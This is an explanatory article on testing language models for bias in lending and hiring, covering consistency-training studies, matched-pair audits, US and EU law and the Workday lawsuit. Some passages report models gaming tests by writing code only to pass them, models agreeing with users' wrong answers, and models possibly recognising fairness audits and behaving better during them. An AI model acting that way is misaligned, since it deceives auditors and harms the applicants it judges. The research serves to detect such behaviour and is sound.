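The row averages are about 0.24 points higher for the White and male versions. This gap does not affect training, which compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so only the difference within a row matters. Half of that difference, 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, is a bonus that an answer gets under its own version of the prompt. Training on such scores teaches the model to tailor its answers to each group, even when the group is irrelevant to the request.

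A developer might try to correct this by requiring equal average scores for the two versions. The difficulty is that scores under different prompts share no common scale. Most reward models learn from the rule

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. If the scores are 3 and 1, the probability is 88%. If they are 103 and 101, it is still 88%. Only the difference counts, so the reward model could add 100 points to every answer under one prompt and predict people's choices just as well. An average score of 9 for men and 6 for women may thus reflect worse answers for women, an arbitrary shift between the prompts, or some of each.

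### Comparing answers under the same prompt

Demir and colleagues tested four ways of linking the two versions during training. The most direct penalizes differences in the probabilities the model gives to each next word, including harmless differences such as "he" in one answer and "she" in the other.

Another method scores each answer under both prompts and uses the average. This lowers the score of an answer that does well only under its own prompt, but that answer can still beat a more consistent one. For example, an answer that scores 10 and 2 averages 6, which beats an answer that scores 5 under both.

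The third method matches the average scores of the two versions directly and has the problem of scale. The fourth solves that problem by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. Before scoring, simple rules rewrite each answer to fit the other person, changing "she can call her doctor" to "he can call his doctor" but leaving phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged.

Suppose a woman and a man ask the same question about saving for retirement. The average scores below are invented.

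| | Scored under the woman's prompt | Scored under the man's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the woman | 6 | 8 |
| Answers to the man | 7 | 9 |

A direct comparison sets 6 against 9 and finds a gap of 3 points. But the man's answers are only 1 point better in each column, so the other 2 points come from the prompt. The method therefore penalizes the gaps within the columns:

½(6 − 7)² + ½(9 − 8)² = 1

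If the answers were equally good, both rows might contain 7 and 9. The penalty would then be zero, although a direct comparison would still show a gap of 2 points.

To reduce the penalty, the method adjusts the reward for each answer. With the weight that Demir and colleagues used, 0.1, an answer to the woman that scores 2 points above her average in each column gains 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 1 × 2) = 0.4. An answer to the man that scores 2 points above his average in each column loses 0.4. If the ordinary reward for each answer is 1, the totals become 1.4 and 0.6. Training still favors good answers for both people, but favors them more strongly for the woman until the gap closes. Part of the gap may close because the man's answers improve more slowly than they otherwise would.

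Answers can get equal average scores and still give different advice, because a reward model reduces each answer to one number. For example, a plan built around index funds could score the same as one built around free budgeting workshops.

### What the matched training achieved

All four methods produced answers that were about as helpful as those from ordinary reinforcement learning and differed less between groups. Three other language models rated the written answers on whether the advice, the tone and the user's assumed ability would stay the same for the other group, and on whether the answer commented on race or gender unprompted. The method that compares answers under the same prompt got the best ratings. The ratings are noisy, since chance-corrected agreement among the three raters on written answers was only 0.26, but each average covers many pairs.

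Matching the next-word probabilities worked well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions but poorly in longer answers. A model trained this way listed ordinary duties such as planning and risk management when asked about the role of a "male change management executive". For a female executive, it added "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion". Small differences in each word's probability had built up over a long answer. This simpler method might be good enough for a lender whose model replies with one word, but probably not for a clinic that sends patients written advice.

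None of the methods made the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning. They slowed the growth of the gaps but did not stop it. Matching average scores directly, for example, left a gap in yes-or-no decisions much larger than the original one. A heavier penalty in the same-prompt method narrowed that gap further, but made the answers less helpful.

Demir and colleagues also trained on a mixture of prompts, applying the penalty only to invariant pairs and the ordinary reward to dependent ones. Written answers to dependent prompts kept their quality, which fell under ordinary reinforcement learning. But the same-prompt method answered fewer multiple-choice questions correctly when the answer should differ between groups, and its gap on yes-or-no decisions ended as large as with no penalty. The yes-or-no result matters most to a lender, which would want a model trained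 on such a mixture and would use it to make decisions.

The study covered one small model, two racial groups and two genders. The rewriting rules change words such as "she" and "Black" but not names, which most hiring audits use to signal race or gender.

### Useful cues lose influence too

A remark such as "I think the answer is B" is sometimes right, so ideally training would teach a model to resist wrong remarks and still benefit from right ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested whether it does. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on 1,213 quiz questions with four methods. Two were Chua and colleagues' training on outputs and Irpan and colleagues' training on activations. The third matched the model's attention (how much it draws on each part of the text), and the fourth matched how often it gave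 the suggested answer.

All four methods made the models follow wrong suggestions less often. To test whether the models also followed correct suggestions less often, Gupta and colleagues took questions that the models got wrong on their own and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. Afterwards, they followed both far less often. The drop for correct suggestions ranged from 2 points smaller to 7 points larger than the drop for wrong ones, depending on the method and model.

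A lender loses nothing by training a model to ignore names, because a name is never good evidence about a loan. Training a model to ignore credentials, however, could discard useful evidence. If an employer trains a model to ignore where a degree came from, the model may do so even for a recent graduate whose degree is the best evidence in the file. A triage model trained to disregard relatives who play down a patient's symptoms might also disregard a relative who correctly reports that the patient has stopped making sense.

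Gupta and colleagues tried to restore the distinction between right and wrong suggestions by using the correct answers to choose the training targets. In one version, they kept the model's answer if it was right, corrected it if only the suggestion was right, and dropped the question if both were wrong. The model then lost less of its ability to use correct suggestions, but it also resisted wrong ones less. They point to a more promising approach by other researchers, who used suggestions that were right half the time and rewarded the model for correct answers. A lender could do something similar only for past loans whose outcome it knows.

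How well the training worked also depended on where the suggestion appeared. Gupta and colleagues had always placed it before the question. Among suggestions that the original Llama model followed at similar rates, training on activations removed 82% of the suggestion's effect when it came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them. Varying the suggestion's position during training on outputs made that method also work for suggestions at the end of the prompt, but in Llama it halved the benefit for suggestions at the front.

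A loan file can contain the applicant's name at the top of the form, in an email address and in the signature. A model trained only on changes to the name at the top could pass a test that edits the same line, but still let the name in the signature affect its decisions on real applications.

One result looked better than it was. After training to match answer rates, Gemma chose option D on 54% of questions when the prompt didn't suggest an answer. A model that favors D seems to resist suggestions of A, B and C, just as a model that refuses every loan seems to ignore applicants' names.

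The training didn't remove the mechanism that carries suggestions to the answer, but apparently weakened its influence. Gupta and colleagues knew from earlier work which few components carry the suggestions. Resetting those components to their values on the prompt without a suggestion corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining errors, much as it did in the original models.

### When the shared answer is wrong

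Consistency training can also strengthen a fault the model already has. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven methods on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some models agreed with users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. Some gamed the measure used to judge them, for example by writing code only to pass the tests. Others gave harmful advice on many subjects after training on risky financial advice, and others relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews.

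The effect depended on the fault. Across all seven methods, 63% of runs reduced gaming and 72% reduced harmful advice, but only 25% reduced agreement with wrong users. The pattern was stronger for training on activations, which cut gaming by 55 percentage points but raised agreement with wrong users by 19.

Africa and Mani argue that whether consistency training removes or reinforces a behavior depends on how stable the behavior is. Gaming took many forms, such as guessing the test cases or repeating a question to raise a count, so a model's answers to related prompts often disagreed and training tended to remove the behavior. Agreeing with the user followed the same template of praise and confirmation in answer after answer, so training reinforced it. In their measurements, the answers of two models of different sizes differed about ten times as much on gaming as on agreement with users.

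This also explains why Irpan and colleagues got the opposite result with the same method. Their models usually answered well when the user expressed no opinion, so the training taught them to copy good answers. Africa and Mani's models had the fault from the start, so the supposedly clean answers they were trained to copy often contained it.

The rest of the mechanism is less clear. Africa and Mani prove that keeping the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common when faulty answers tend to score higher, and less common when they tend to score lower. In practice, the scores had little connection with the faults, and keeping a single answer without selection often worked as well. They conclude that most of the changes came from training on a new mix of the model's own text. But training on unselected answers, as a control, didn't increase agreement with wrong users, so selection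 or revision seems to matter for that fault.

The danger may be smaller for a model that a lender would buy. Agreement with wrong users rose by about 20 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without ordinary post-training, and hardly changed in the version that had it. The faults were also artificial. But the same risk follows from the goal of the training, whatever the fault. In its simplest form, the loss is

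loss = d(f(x), f(T(x)))

where d measures the difference between the answers to a file and to its edited version. The correct decision appears nowhere in this formula. The loss is zero if both answers are right and zero if both are wrong.

Suppose a model refuses a creditworthy applicant a loan under seven of ten wordings and approves it under three. Two different wordings chosen at random give different decisions 47% of the time. Training the model on its majority answer could reduce this rate to zero by making it refuse the loan under all ten wordings, but the applicant would lose a 30% chance of a correct decision. If the model had approved the loan under seven wordings, the same training would have corrected the other three decisions.

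Garg and colleagues' loss and Demir and colleagues' rewards each include a second term that pushes the model somewhat toward good answers. Garg and colleagues base that term on correct labels, while Demir and colleagues base it on a prediction of what people prefer to read, which is a poor substitute for knowing whether a borrower will repay.

### Which methods have faced real decisions

Most of these methods have faced only quizzes, comments or chat.

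| Study | Target of the training | Tested on | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Equal scores for swapped comments | Detecting toxic comments | A small text classifier |
| Chua and colleagues | Own answer to the clean prompt | Mostly multiple-choice questions | GPT-3.5 |
| Irpan and colleagues | Own answer or activations on the clean prompt | Multiple-choice questions and harmful requests | Gemma 2 and 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
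| Hejabi and colleagues | Majority answer across wordings | Language benchmarks | Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B |
| Prabhune and colleagues | Equally varied text for men and women | Questions about jobs and investments | Llama-3.2-1B |
| Demir and colleagues | Equal average rewards for the two versions | Chat requests, health questions and yes-or-no decisions | Qwen3-4B |

Only Demir and colleagues measured high-stakes decisions. They used 70 of Tamkin and colleagues' invented cases, which include loan approvals, and compared how strongly the model leaned toward yes for each group. Prabhune and colleagues' job questions are about careers and don't involve hiring decisions. None of the six studies tested its method on matched resumes, mortgage files or emergency patients.

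### A checklist for a trained model

The lender should set aside some matched pairs before training and run them on the original model, the trained model and a control that gets the same amount of training on the model's own answers to unedited files. Without the control, the lender might credit the matched pairs with an improvement that any extra training would have produced. The lender should also repeat the tests after any later fine-tuning, because in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, 125 steps of unrelated training made every model, including the original, more responsive to suggestions.

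1. Unseen cues. New files with the old names test only whether the training carries over to new applicants. The lender should also use names that the training left out, and then other kinds of cue, such as a college or a membership. For wording, it should hold back several phrasings of the default rate.

2. New positions. The tester moves the same cue to the top of the file, the middle, the signature and the last line before the question, and reports the flip rate for each place separately. An average could hide a failure in one of them.

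3. Cases where the answer should change. These include dependent pairs, such as an applicant who no longer qualifies for a program, and ordinary changes in the facts, such as a drop in income from $58,000 to $28,000. For credentials, the tester needs some files in which the credential is good evidence and some in which it is misleading. Gupta and colleagues set a useful standard for some of their tests. The influence of misleading cues should fall by at least 5 percentage points, and the influence of helpful ones by no more than half as much.

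4. Accuracy. The lender checks the model's decisions on past loans whose outcome it knows, under every wording, and compares the overall approval rate before and after training. If the flip rate falls from 10% to 2% while the share of correct decisions falls from 85% to 80%, the lender should keep the original model and look for another fix.

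## What a pass or a fail establishes, in practice and in law

A model can pass every matched-pair test and still make bad decisions, or approve far fewer people from one group. Suppose a lender compares three models on 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants, and 700 people in each group would repay. The first model refuses everyone. The second approves anyone who lives in certain neighborhoods, where 60% of the White applicants and 30% of the Black applicants live. People in those neighborhoods are no more likely to repay than people elsewhere. The third weighs each applicant's finances but sometimes changes its decision when the name changes, about equally often in each direction.

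| Model | Flip rate for names | Correct decisions | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | 0% | 30% | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| Approves by neighborhood | 0% | 48% | 60% | 30% | 0.50 |
| Weighs finances, with some sensitivity to names | 3% | 85% | 68% | 67% | 0.99 |

The last model is the only one worth using, but it is also the only one that violates framing invariance for names, so the lender should hide names from it.

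Barach found the same limit in census records. Correcting decisions that a protected trait had changed brought the groups' rates of favorable decisions much closer together but did not make them equal. The features Barach classed as merit, such as education and weekly working hours, correlate with race, sex and age.

### Unequal treatment and unequal results

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race. Disparate impact means using a practice that applies to everybody but excludes one group much more often, without a good enough business reason. A matched-pair test of names mainly checks for disparate treatment, because the two applicants differ only in name. It can't rule out disparate impact, because it doesn't compare the real applicants from one group with those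 from another.

Even in a disparate treatment case, the test doesn't establish intent, which plaintiffs generally have to prove. A directional gap shows that a model's decisions depend on a name, but not that anyone meant them to. An employer that saw the gap and kept using the model unchanged would probably have a harder time denying intent.

A disparate impact claim usually starts from adverse impact, a markedly lower selection rate for one group, whatever the cause. Under the federal four-fifths guideline, investigators divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and look more closely if the result is below 0.8. The neighborhood model's ratio is 0.5. Adverse impact is not illegal in itself, because the employer can defend the practice as necessary for the job. The plaintiff can then reply that a less discriminatory method would work as well.

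Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, apply the guideline together with a test of statistical significance:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are their numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate of both groups combined. They report adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and z is at least 1.96.

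The example tables in New York City's *The Rules of the City of New York* show why both conditions matter. In one, a screening tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants and 170 of 390 Black applicants. The ratio is 0.84, so the tool passes the guideline, but z is 2.6, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The same tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 White men. That ratio is 0.79, which fails the guideline, but z is 0.9, and selecting one more of the 17 women would raise the ratio to 0.90.

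The ratio also depends heavily on the share of people selected. In Gao and colleagues' audit, GPT-3.5-turbo advanced about nine in ten candidates, so a gap of about 2 percentage points gives a ratio of 0.98. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, employers called back fewer than one in ten applicants, so a gap of about 3 points gives a ratio of 0.67.

A tester shouldn't use 0.8 as the pass mark for matched pairs. The 0.8 guideline tolerates some difference between groups of real applicants because their qualifications may differ, but the two files in a matched pair have the same qualifications. If a model approved 60% of files under White names and 48% of the same files under Black names, the ratio would be exactly 0.8, yet in at least 12% of the pairs the applicant would have lost the loan because of a name.

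### Four million real applications

Bommasani and colleagues examined how a hiring tool affected real applicants. Their data came from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. About 3.4 million people submitted 4.2 million applications.

The tool scored applicants on up to 16 short online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. It was not a language model and didn't read resumes. For each client, pymetrics trained a program to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. Applicants who scored above 0.5 got a recommendation, and employers usually rejected the rest.

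These programs worked only from the games, so changing an applicant's name could not have changed the score. They would have passed any name-swapping test with a flip rate of zero.

When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the positions, the tool also passed the four-fifths guideline. It recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so the lowest rate was 0.90 times the highest. They then examined each position separately, as US guidelines do for hiring. Among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% showed adverse impact against them, after correcting for the number of tests. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions did.

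Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' summary for general readers, explains how pooling results across jobs can hide racial bias. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the average. Grouping the positions by occupation also hid most of the bias, except in architecture and engineering.

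Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications to the affected positions, 25.9% of all the applications they submitted. If the tool had recommended Black applicants for those positions as often as it recommended the most favored group, another 11,513 of these applications would have gone forward.

These disparities appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each program before using it. Raghavan and Kim (2026) describe a mismatch that may matter here. Courts use statistical tests to examine what a practice has already done, while developers use them as fairness targets when building a model. A model that meets the target on the developer's data can still miss it when different people apply.

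Only about 40% of applicants in the study reported their race, and the researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. They therefore can't say whether a less discriminatory program would have served the employers equally well, or whether any of the disparities were illegal. Tools that read resumes may behave differently from the one studied. But the central comparison doesn't depend on how the tool works, because any screening system can look fair on average while excluding one group from particular jobs.

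Consistency can also do harm. A wrongful rejection does limited harm if the next employer judges the applicant independently, but if both employers use the same vendor, the same error can lead to rejection each time. Among people who applied to ten positions, the tool recommended 4% for none of them, more than chance would predict. Bommasani and colleagues ran the same calculation on Kline and colleagues' resume experiment and found about as many complete rejections as independent decisions would produce.

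### New York City's yearly audit

New York City's Local Law 144 is the American law that deals most directly with hiring software. Employers may not use an automated tool to screen applicants for jobs in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. These figures measure adverse impact, and the rule doesn't mention matched pairs.

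Local Law 144 doesn't set a pass mark either. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the city department that enforces the law, explains that employers must publish a summary of the results but that this law doesn't require them to act on it. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply, although other laws against discrimination would apply.

Auditors normally have to use historical data, records of the tool's decisions about real candidates. They may use test data if too few records exist for a statistically significant audit, and DCWP has set no requirements for how to produce it. An auditor could apparently build matched resumes. But because each White applicant would be matched with a Black applicant at the same address, the neighborhood model would have a ratio of 1.00, compared with 0.50 among real applicants. An auditor who uses matched pairs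 should explain that they can't show how a proxy affects real applicants. Matched pairs make more sense as an addition to an ordinary audit, which the rules permit because they set only minimum requirements.

The city's guidance also allows auditors to combine data from several employers, even if those employers hired for different kinds of jobs. Bommasani and colleagues criticize this because the adverse impact in their own data disappeared when they pooled it. They recommend calculating the ratio separately for each position.

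The New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit, citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of compliance, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November note to clients, the law firm WilmerHale predicts more aggressive enforcement by DCWP, which has gained staff, money and a data analysis division. The firm advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

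### The Workday case

The most closely watched American lawsuit over hiring software is mainly about disparate impact. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after employers that used its tools rejected him more than 100 times. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (BIN 1230, 2026) reports that the judge rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the disparate impact claim proceed.

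On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin also allowed claims under California law and a disability claim to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The disability claim concerns proxies such as gaps in employment history. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it.

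Workday responded that its technology looks only at job qualifications, not at traits like race, age or disability. If that is true, its tools should pass a test that changes only a stated trait. But passing would not settle a disparate impact claim, because a qualification can exclude one group more than another.

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent much larger classes of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked Lin to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age discrimination claim. It argued that each customer chooses which features to switch on, that recruiters make the decisions, and that most of these people have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It added that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs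 obtained contains no ages. The court has not ruled on these arguments, and Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

A matched-pair test could resolve part of this dispute. Mobley's resume lists Morehouse College, which the plaintiffs say could have signaled race. An expert with access to the software could score the resume as submitted, replace Morehouse with a college of similar standing, and score it again with the same employer settings. A lower score for Morehouse would be evidence that the feature responds to the cue. It would not show that the employer had switched the feature on, or that a recruiter had paid attention to the score.

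### Other laws on hiring and credit

Illinois has taken a broader approach than New York. Since January 1, 2026, employers there have had to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and they may not use it to discriminate (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). Colorado's 2024 law originally required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and yearly assessments of high-risk systems. Legislators later postponed its start to June 30, 2026, and took up proposals to replace it, so a company should work from the current statute rather than from summaries of the original.

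Disparate impact has lost political support at the federal level. President Trump's Executive Order 14281, issued in 2025, put the theory under scrutiny, and in May 2026 Bommasani and colleagues still considered the order's effect on employment law unclear. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, the federal rule against discrimination in credit. If the proposal is adopted, claims under that rule would mainly concern disparate treatment, the kind of discrimination that a matched-pair test addresses best.

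Regulation B gives lenders another reason to run such tests. It generally forbids them to ask about race when someone applies for credit other than a home loan, so a lender that makes personal loans may have no records from which to calculate approval rates by race. A test on invented files doesn't need those records. The regulation also protects the results of certain voluntary self-tests, such as those with paired applicants, from disclosure if the test creates information the lender couldn't get from its loan files and the lender corrects any likely violation. Before testing a language model, a lender should ask its lawyers whether the test qualifies for this protection.

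The EU AI Act classes software that screens job applicants, assesses individuals' creditworthiness or triages emergency patients as high-risk. Providers must check their data for bias and test their systems against metrics and thresholds they set beforehand. A flip rate with a written limit would qualify, but the Act doesn't prescribe one. These duties were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest, so providers need to check the current text for the start date.

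None of these laws names a matched-pair test as a requirement, and none treats passing one as proof of compliance.

### Setting a pass mark

The law sets no limit for matched pairs, so the organization has to choose one, and it should choose before seeing any results. Almost every language model would fail a limit of zero because of noise. A more useful way to set the limit is to start from the number of people affected.

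Flips and gaps need separate limits because they harm people differently. Suppose an employer screens 10,000 applicants a year, of whom 2,000 are Black. If changing the name flips decisions 1 percentage point more often than the noise baseline, roughly 100 of the 10,000 applicants would have received a different decision under another name. If the gap is 1 percentage point against Black applicants, about 20 of them lose an interview. An employer might accept the first figure for a while but not the second, or might set both limits at the same value.

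Limits should be tighter where a mistake does more harm, and they can differ by the direction of the error. In a hospital that sees 10,000 patients a year at triage level 2, a 1% rate of flips to a less urgent level would delay about 100 people who might be having a heart attack. The hospital might allow 0.1%, or about ten people, and accept more flips toward greater urgency. A strict limit also requires a large test. If none of n pairs shows the dangerous flip, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, so the hospital would need around 3,000 pairs with no such flip to support a 0.1% limit.

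A pass applies only to the system as it was tested. New York's yearly audit is too infrequent for a hosted model, which its provider can change overnight. Employers should rerun the full set after any change to the model, the prompt, the file template or the cutoff. Raising a cutoff from 70 to 75 changes no scores, but it makes different applicants borderline. Between full tests, a weekly run of 500 pairs would usually detect a new gap of about 3 points, assuming 5% of pairs flip.

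### Including the people who review the decisions

The pass mark should apply to the final decision as well as the model's answer. Suppose a model rejects 40 of 100 resumes under White names and the same 40 under Black names. Recruiters then review the rejections and reinstate 10 of the White-named candidates but only 5 of the Black-named ones. The model's decisions show no gap, but the employer interviews 70 candidates under White names and 65 under Black names.

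Reviewers can also correct a gap, and research on their influence is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite studies in which following an algorithm's advice led employers to better or less conventional candidates, and another in which people who saw such advice made more discriminatory decisions than people who decided without it.

The employer can test the reviewers by giving the two versions of a file to different people, since a reviewer who saw both would suspect a test. Each version comes with the model's actual recommendation. The employer can then repeat the test with the model's recommendation reversed, to see whether reviewers catch its mistakes equally often for both groups.

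Matched pairs can also help reviewers find the cases that need review. In Barach's census data, reviewers who checked the 5% of decisions that protected traits had shifted most would have found 55% of the candidates those traits had harmed, compared with 6% if they had picked the same share of decisions by group membership. This works best when software can rescore every real file with the traits neutralized, which is easier for a table of data than for a resume full of indirect cues to those traits.

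### Can a model tell that it is taking a test?

A model that recognized a fairness test and behaved better during it could pass and still discriminate when making real decisions. The models in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit usually recognized side-by-side copies of an application as a fairness test.

Evidence that recognizing a test changes models' decisions is much weaker. The models ranked those copies equally, but that was also the right answer. Karvonen and Marks found gaps under realistic prompts but not simple ones, which is also consistent with recognition changing decisions, but the added company details could have caused the gaps whether or not the models suspected a test.

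An employer can check whether a model behaves differently when told about an audit by running the same matched pairs with and without a line stating that the files belong to a fairness audit. If the gap is 3 points without the line and zero with it, the model does behave differently, and any audit it can detect is unreliable. If the gap stays at 3 points, the line made no difference, though the model might have detected the audit both times. The employer should therefore also make the files look like ordinary ones, send them one at a time, and mix them with real applications in a copy of the working system that can't contact anyone.

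### One audit, from counts to verdict

The counts in the following audit are invented. An employer wants to use a language model to choose whom to interview for customer service and accounting jobs. The employer's auditor takes 4,000 different resumes, 2,500 for customer service and 1,500 for accounting, and runs each through the model twice, once with a White-sounding name and once with a Black-sounding name.

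| | Black-named version: interview | Black-named version: reject |
|---|---|---|
| White-named version: interview | 2,480 | 112 |
| White-named version: reject | 68 | 1,340 |

The model changed its decision in 112 + 68 = 180 pairs, a flip rate of 4.5%. To measure the noise, the auditor ran another 4,000 pairs, swapping each name for another from the same racial group. The decision flipped in 152 of these pairs, or 3.8%. The difference is 0.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.6.

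The directional gap is (112 − 68) / 4,000, or 1.1 points in favor of White names. McNemar's statistic is 43² / 180, about 10.3, well above the usual threshold of 3.84. The confidence interval is

gap ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 1.1 ± 0.7 points

where b is 112, c is 68 and n is 4,000. The true gap is probably between 0.4 and 1.8 points.

The auditor then checks whether the model responds to relevant facts by removing a required license from 200 accounting resumes that had earned an interview. The model rejects 190 of the edited versions. Its decisions also match those of a panel of experienced recruiters on 440 of 500 other resumes.

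Finally, the auditor examines what happened to real applicants during a trial.

| Job | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 2,800 of 4,000 (70%) | 650 of 1,000 (65%) | 0.93 |
| Accounting | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 160 of 500 (32%) | 0.58 |
| Both together | 3,900 of 6,000 (65%) | 810 of 1,500 (54%) | 0.83 |

Pooling the two jobs in an audit would give a ratio of 0.83, above the four-fifths guideline's threshold of 0.8. For accounting alone, the ratio is 0.58 and z is 9.2.

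The employer had written down its limits before the test:

| Check | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips caused by names | Less than 2 points above the noise baseline, including the whole interval | 0.7 points, at most about 1.6 | Pass |
| Gap between names | Whole interval within 1 point of zero | 0.4 to 1.8 points | Fail |
| Missing license | At least 90% rejected | 95% | Pass |
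| Agreement with recruiters | At least 85% | 88% | Pass |
| Real selection rates, for each job | Ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.93 and 0.58 | Fail for accounting |

The employer shouldn't use the model as it stands for either job. For customer service, the employer can remove names and other obvious cues, rerun the audit with pairs that differ in the remaining cues, and then test its recruiters. If both sets of results meet the limits, it can start using the model for that job.

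Hiding names won't close the gap between Black and White applicants in accounting. In the 1,500 accounting pairs, the model chose only the White-named version 45 times and only the Black-named version 25 times, a gap of 1.3 points. The gap among real applicants is 23 points, so something else must account for most of it. The auditor should first compare applicants who have the license and similar experience, then test pairs that differ in college or past employer. If the model favors people who trained at a few famous firms, the employer has to decide whether the job requires that training, and whether a short accounting test would find good candidates without excluding so many Black applicants.
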